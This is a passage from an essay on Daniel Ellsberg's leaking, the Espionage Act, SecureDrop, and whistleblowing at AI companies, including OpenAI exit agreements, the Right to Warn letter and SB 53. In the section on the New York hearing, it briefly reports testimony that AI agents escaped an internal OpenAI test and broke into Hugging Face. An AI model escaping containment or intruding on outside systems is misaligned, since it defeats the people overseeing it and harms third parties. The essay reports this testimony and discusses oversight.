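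Some of those Afghan reports were only six months old when WikiLeaks published them, while the newest of the Pentagon Papers had been three years old. Recent documents are more dangerous to publish, but Ellsberg saw their recency as an advantage because his great regret was releasing his own too late. He made an exception for diplomacy, and told the London court that he had held back the negotiating volumes in 1971 so that the United States could not use their release as a pretext for leaving the peace talks. Manning could not have checked about 250,000 diplomatic cables for ongoing negotiations in the same way.

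### Did anyone get hurt?

John Kerry, the secretary of state, said of Snowden on CNN in 2013 that "people may die as a consequence of what this man did", because terrorists might learn how to avoid surveillance. The government had made similar claims about Manning's files. Ellsberg replied in London that at Manning's court-martial the government had been unable to point to a single death. The prosecutor read out allegations that some informants named in the files had fled their countries, and that the Taliban had said it would search the files for informants. Ellsberg answered that the government had refused to help WikiLeaks remove names. He also said the danger had to be weighed against wars that had killed more than a million people and created 37 million refugees.

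The lack of known deaths is important evidence, but people who have to flee their countries are also harmed. A good outcome also doesn't prove that the risk was reasonable when Manning took it. The most serious failure came in 2011, when the full set of cables appeared online with names included. Goetz blamed two *Guardian* journalists who had printed the password in a book, and said that others published the files first. WikiLeaks then released them too, and its former newspaper partners condemned it. Whoever deserves the blame, one password exposed the whole collection, which could not have happened with Ellsberg's photocopies.

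### Staying to face trial

Kerry also complained that Snowden had fled the country. In May 2014 he praised Ellsberg for having gone to court and said Snowden should "man up and come back to the United States". This complaint didn't apply to Manning, who stood trial and went to prison.

Ellsberg replied that he had stayed because he could still campaign. Before surrendering in 1971, he had spent 13 days in hiding, the last three in defiance of an arrest order, and he compared this to Snowden's flight to Hong Kong. The court released him on the day he surrendered. It later set his bond at $50,000, and he spoke against the war at rallies and in the press for the 23 months he was under indictment. He wrote that Snowden had "zero chance" of bail and would sit in a cell, unable to speak, as Manning had. Ellsberg was probably right about Snowden, because a judge would have considered him likely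 to flee. But some Espionage Act defendants have been free while awaiting trial, including Thomas Drake, the NSA whistleblower whose case collapsed in 2011.

Ellsberg's more important argument was that a trial would not let Snowden explain himself. The Espionage Act has no public-interest defence, which would let defendants argue that the public needed the information they disclosed. In *Snowden Would Not Get a Fair Trial* (2014), Ellsberg described learning this at his own trial in 1973. He had saved his reasons for the witness stand, hoping they would carry more weight under oath. When his lawyer asked why he had copied the papers, the prosecutor objected that the question was irrelevant, and the judge agreed. The lawyer protested that he had never heard of a defendant who was not allowed to tell the jury why he had acted, but the judge did not change his ruling.

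Judges in later leak cases were no more generous to defendants. According to Ellsberg, the judge in Drake's case barred him from using the words "whistleblowing" and "overclassification". In the case of Stephen Kim, a State Department contractor, the judge ruled that prosecutors did not have to show that the leaked information could damage national security. Manning's judge would not hear arguments about her intent, the lack of damage or the benefits of the leak until after her conviction.

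The law therefore mostly ignores the distinctions critics draw between Ellsberg and his successors. A leaker who reads every page and holds back the dangerous ones has no better defence than one who copies a whole server, though a judge may consider the difference at sentencing. A public-interest defence would give leakers a reason to be selective. It wouldn't guarantee Snowden an acquittal, because a jury could accept his reasons for exposing the collection of phone records but reject his reasons for handing over files on foreign spying.

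Ellsberg's claim that he had faced trial in "a different America" is only partly right. He had no public-interest defence in 1973 either, and he went free because the White House had committed crimes against him. He wrote that those acts, including a plan to have men attack him at a rally, were "today all regarded as legal", which is a considerable exaggeration.

### Trying to be prosecuted

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government may use the Espionage Act against people who leak to the public. In 2021, at age 90, Ellsberg tried to bring it a test case. Most of his nuclear papers were lost, but he still had a top-secret 1966 study of the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis, when Chinese forces shelled islands held by Taiwan. It showed that American military leaders had pushed for a nuclear first strike on China, accepting that the Soviet Union might retaliate and that millions would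 die. The government had censored the pages about this when it released the study.

Ellsberg gave the full version to Charlie Savage of the *New York Times*, who described the disclosure in *New Leak by Daniel Ellsberg* (2021). In *Why Daniel Ellsberg Tried to Get Prosecuted Near His Life's End*, republished by Reader Supported News, Savage explained that tension over Taiwan was rising again and Ellsberg thought Pentagon planners were probably drawing up nuclear options that the public ought to debate. Ellsberg also hoped to be charged so that he could challenge the law.

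The government never prosecuted Ellsberg. He dared it to again in a BBC interview in 2022, but died in June 2023 without getting a test case of the Espionage Act. The government could choose whether to prosecute, and it had little to gain from putting a famous 90-year-old on trial over a 55-year-old document. Assange's case didn't settle whether the Act was constitutional either, because he pleaded guilty to one charge under it in 2024.

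The release also shows how hard Ellsberg found it to follow his own advice to disclose early. At a conference in 2021, he introduced the study as "a truth that I've had for 50 years", according to Democracy Now!'s *The Pentagon Papers at 50* (2021). But Gosztola (2023) reported that Ellsberg had made at least one earlier attempt, giving the study to another *Times* reporter, Tom Wicker, without Savage's knowledge.

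### The Freedom of the Press Foundation

Ellsberg co-founded the Freedom of the Press Foundation in December 2012 to support journalism that exposes government secrets. It began by collecting donations for outlets such as WikiLeaks, which Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had cut off in 2010 without a court order. Glenn Greenwald, another co-founder, recalled in *We're Told Never to Meet Our Childhood Heroes* that the founders worried about being held liable if prosecutors later charged WikiLeaks. In March 2013 the Foundation published a leaked recording of Manning telling the military court why she had acted. The recording let the public hear her voice for the first time, the Foundation noted in *FPF Publishes Leaked Audio of Bradley Manning's Statement* (2013). Snowden joined the Foundation's board in 2014.

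The Foundation also develops SecureDrop, a free system that lets sources send files to a newsroom anonymously. The programmer Aaron Swartz and the journalist Kevin Poulsen created the first version, which the *New Yorker* launched in 2013, and the Foundation took over the project later that year. It works roughly as follows:

1. The source visits the newsroom's SecureDrop site through Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from.
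2. The site gives the source a random codename and doesn't ask for a name or an email address.
3. The source uploads files or writes a message, which the system encrypts and stores on a server that the newsroom controls.
4. A journalist moves the files to a computer that is never connected to the internet and decrypts them there.
5. The source can return with the codename to read replies and answer questions.

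Dozens of news organisations have adopted SecureDrop, including the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian*. In his 2020 statement, Ellsberg credited WikiLeaks with pioneering this kind of technology and said that most major news outlets, and even the CIA, had since set up their own secure channels.

SecureDrop reduces the fear that Ellsberg thought kept insiders quiet, and it lets journalists review the files before anyone publishes them. But it can't protect a source whose employer logs who opened or copied each file. Reducing that fear may also encourage people with poor judgement to leak. And the public can't question an anonymous source as easily as it could question Ellsberg after he gave himself up.

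## Does Ellsberg's case apply to people inside AI companies?

Ellsberg said very little about artificial intelligence. In *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview mainly about nuclear war, he called it crazy to be confident that humans will survive "nuclear weapons, climate change, artificial intelligence, genetic engineering, biological warfare".

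Ellsberg's son Michael tried to interest him in AI in 2023, the year Ellsberg died. Michael described the attempt to the podcaster Liron Shapira in November 2025 (*Facing AI Doom, Lessons from Daniel Ellsberg (Pentagon Papers)*). Ellsberg was "agnostic" about whether AI might cause a catastrophe and thought the question was outside his field. He tried a chatbot but wasn't impressed, and seems to have noticed mainly its mistakes.

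Michael Ellsberg nevertheless thinks his father's principle applies. He argues that if people at an AI company know of internal estimates that put the danger much higher than their leaders admit, they owe that information to the public. He says he knows his father would have agreed. He also believes that anyone who sees even a 10% chance that their work will end humanity should quit, take a pay cut and speak out. He is less certain of his father's view on this, saying Daniel would "probably agree with" it if someone had persuaded him about the danger of AI. Michael puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 99%, so he may overestimate how easily he could have persuaded his father.

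Shapira also draws the comparison with Ellsberg. The open letter and legal proposals described below rest on similar reasoning but don't mention him.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The debate about AI whistleblowers began largely with one employee's refusal to sign a contract. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he thought safety was losing out to speed. OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it would have stopped former staff from criticising OpenAI even on the basis of public facts.

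Kokotajlo's equity was worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI but wasn't yet sure what he would say. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, describes what followed. He disclosed his refusal online on 11 May, and the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements on 17 May. OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to take it back, but Vox reported that he and other senior leaders had signed off on it. OpenAI then dropped the clause from its standard exit agreement and said it would release most former staff. By one estimate more than 500 people had signed, and only five have said publicly that the company released them.

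On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", in words quoted by Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The letter asked companies to:

1. stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism;
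2. create a way for staff to report concerns anonymously;
3. support a culture of open criticism;
4. not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks.

OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that spring. Ellsberg told insiders not to go through channels, so he would probably have valued the first and last demands more than the hotline.

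### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In seven social media posts, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, was acting responsibly. The posts had 169 million views within five days, according to the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

Coxon had spent four months at Anthropic and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. He was therefore warning about where the industry was heading rather than accusing Anthropic of a particular hidden wrong.

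Anthropic's leaders largely accepted the warning. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", then published a plan to keep building. Altman and Elon Musk also said within days that AI development needed to slow down.

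On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports that Coxon also said AI now writes most of the code at these companies and "people do not check it that carefully anymore". Gioino also reports that Kokotajlo, who testified under subpoena, described AI agents that had escaped an internal OpenAI test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kokotajlo said OpenAI took days to find out.

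The public warnings by Kokotajlo, the letter's signatories and Coxon followed some of Ellsberg's advice:

| | Timing | Documents | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg's advice | Act before the harm | Bring proof | Speak while still in office |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Before the feared harm | None in his public posts | Had resigned |
| "Right to Warn", 2024 | Before the feared harm | None with the letter | Five of thirteen still employed |
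| Coxon, 2026 | Before the feared harm | None in his posts | Resigned the same day |

The missing documents matter more for some claims than for others. A reporter could easily check Kokotajlo's account of the exit agreements because hundreds of people had signed them, and OpenAI backed down within a day. Coxon's claim about unchecked code would be much stronger with internal records of how much code the staff review. No document could settle the forecast that humanity will probably lose control.

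### Leaving or staying

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had endorsed the 2024 letter, published an article called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He urged safety-minded staff to leave the companies developing the most capable models.

Ellsberg's advice partly supports Bengio's, because Ellsberg distrusted the idea of staying in a job to soften a bad policy. But he also wanted dissenters to speak while they still had access, and a researcher who has left can't see the next model's test results. If the most cautious staff leave first, the people who remain may be less likely to report a problem. Michael Ellsberg's call to quit has the same drawbacks.

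In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies spoke out without leaving their jobs by signing "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) listed under the heading "Build the brake". Signing in such numbers reduces the fear of ostracism that Ellsberg thought kept insiders quiet, because a company would find it hard to shun 1,200 people. But a petition shows what employees believe and gives outsiders little new evidence about what the companies are doing.

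### Where the comparison is strong and weak

The pressures Ellsberg described exist in AI companies. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired from its Ethical AI team, said she had been terrified that she would never work in technology again. The financial pressure may be stronger than in government, because a Pentagon official risked a salary and a pension, while an AI researcher may own shares worth millions that gain value when the company succeeds. Michael Ellsberg sees another similarity in the leaders' motives. No president wanted to be the one who lost Vietnam, and AI executives say that if they don't build the technology, a rival or China will.

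The comparison is weaker on concealment, because Ellsberg exposed presidents who hid their pessimism, while several AI leaders say openly that their technology could be catastrophic. Hubinger has publicly put the chance of human extinction this decade at over 10%. So it is unclear whether any company has the hidden, much worse estimates that Michael Ellsberg has in mind.

Amodei's response to Coxon led paddo to conclude that their disagreement "was never about the facts". That goes too far, because a company can be frank about the general danger and still hide a failed test or a security breach. At the New York hearing, the council speaker asked company representatives to quantify the worst-case risk. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered "I don't know" and added that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable.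 If OpenAI has a written estimate, the public would have good reason to want it.

Even a leaked estimate would prove less than Ellsberg's documents did. Captain Herrick's cable concerned whether an attack had happened a few hours earlier. An internal forecast of AI catastrophe could show that executives had misled the public about what their staff believed, but not that the staff were right. Well-informed researchers disagree widely about these forecasts.

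The dangerous conduct may also be legal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose testers find that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model anyway. It's uncertain whether any of this would be illegal. Rahul Sagar's conditions for a justified leak, which require a violation of law, might therefore rule out exposing it, though Candice Delmas's would probably allow it. Of all the cases, this one is closest to the Tonkin Gulf, because the company lies about a specific finding that its own staff recorded.

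AI companies protect their secrets mainly through contracts and trade-secret law, so an employee who reveals them is more likely to face a lawsuit than a charge under the Espionage Act. But the public has a weaker claim to a company's engineering secrets than to the truth about a war fought in its name. Ellsberg admired Merrell Williams for copying a tobacco company's files, but those files exposed a danger to customers and were unlikely to help anyone do harm.

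Leaking some AI documents could cause harm. A full safety report might reveal how to get past a model's safeguards. Leaked model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, would let other people run the model without the company's controls. Leaked research methods could help rivals catch up, which would intensify the race Coxon fears. Ellsberg accepted that some secrets, such as nuclear weapons data, needed protecting, and he let Senator Fulbright see volumes that he kept from the newspapers. An AI employee could similarly give the full test results to a government body and tell the public only that the model had failed.

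### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first US state law with protections specifically for AI whistleblowers. It covers employees who have "reasonable cause" to believe there is a catastrophic risk and who tell regulators, the state attorney general or their own managers. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* describes a catastrophic risk as one that endangers 50 lives or threatens $1 billion in damage. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law overall in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but welcomes its requirements for a secure internal channel and for notices telling staff their rights.

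Early drafts of the law would have protected any employee, contractor or board member. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments made between 2 and 5 September limited the new protections to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who comes across a danger outside their own job may not qualify, and contractors, who often outnumber employees in the industry, would not. The law also doesn't mention the loss of equity. Federal laws for aviation, railways and car makers are broader, covering contractors and any safety hazard.

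Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower protection. He said companies feared for their trade secrets, and that wider protection would let more people use it unfairly. The newspaper couldn't find out who had asked for the changes to the whistleblower section.

The newspaper's conclusion that SB 53 protects almost nobody who speaks before harm occurs also seems too harsh, because an employee with reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe doesn't have to wait for it or prove that it will happen. The bigger gap is for smaller dangers, such as a system that might kill ten people. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that an older California law protects employees in every industry who report suspected violations of law to the government or a superior. That law could protect an engineer outside the safety team who reports a company for breaking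 SB 53's disclosure rules, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken a law. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model. No contract could waive these rights, so an agreement like OpenAI's could not block such a report. Whistleblowers who suffered retaliation could take their claims to federal court and win double back pay.

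In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, this time covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). By mid-October the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Congress was still debating the bill's contents in early December, so the amendment had not become law.

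Even a strong law may be hard to use. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove whether such a dismissal was retaliation.

Ellsberg recommended going to Congress and the press, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who goes to the press. Kokotajlo's case supports Ellsberg's distrust of official channels. Publicity changed OpenAI's policy on equity in a day, while OpenAI whistleblowers' July 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission has led to no publicly known action. Internal persuasion has also failed. A former Google DeepMind researcher told the New York hearing that he had sent the lab's chief executive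 25 pages of proposed limits on a Pentagon contract. According to Stan (2026), ‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’, he said Google signed the contract while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals.

Reports to the federal government might be no more effective under President Trump, who has called fears about AI a "hoax". Publishing the exit agreements carried little risk because they contained nothing dangerous. But the case for protecting only confidential reports to officials is much stronger when a document describes how a model could help someone mount an attack, provided that some official will act on the reports.

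### What happened to those who spoke

The AI Whistleblower Initiative has followed up on six named whistleblowers from AI and other large technology companies. It reports that all six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and that in every case the company changed something. Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, influenced online safety laws in the European Union and Britain. Jack Poulson spent about a month seeking answers inside Google about a censored search engine for China. He then resigned and campaigned against the project, and Google dropped it.

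The personal consequences for the six varied more. Three founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company they criticised. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed.

The Initiative campaigns for whistleblowers and chose its 22 published cases from more than 70, so those cases don't show how often speaking out works. It relied on public sources, which are likely to miss people everyone ignored, and it didn't ask the companies for their side. "Some form of company-level change" also includes limited changes, such as Microsoft's updates to the safety features of an image generator that stayed on the market.

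The other sixteen cases are anonymous disclosures to journalists, most of them between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern Musk's xAI. In one, insiders said OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. In another, a leaked 200-page Meta document showed that the company allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. After it was published, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. Like Haugen's files, the document gave officials something specific to act on, as Ellsberg had advised.

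Anonymity may not last, however, because SecureDrop cannot stop a company from searching its own records for the source. One of the sixteen disclosures, from February 2026, described how OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal records and identify which employees had seen the information.
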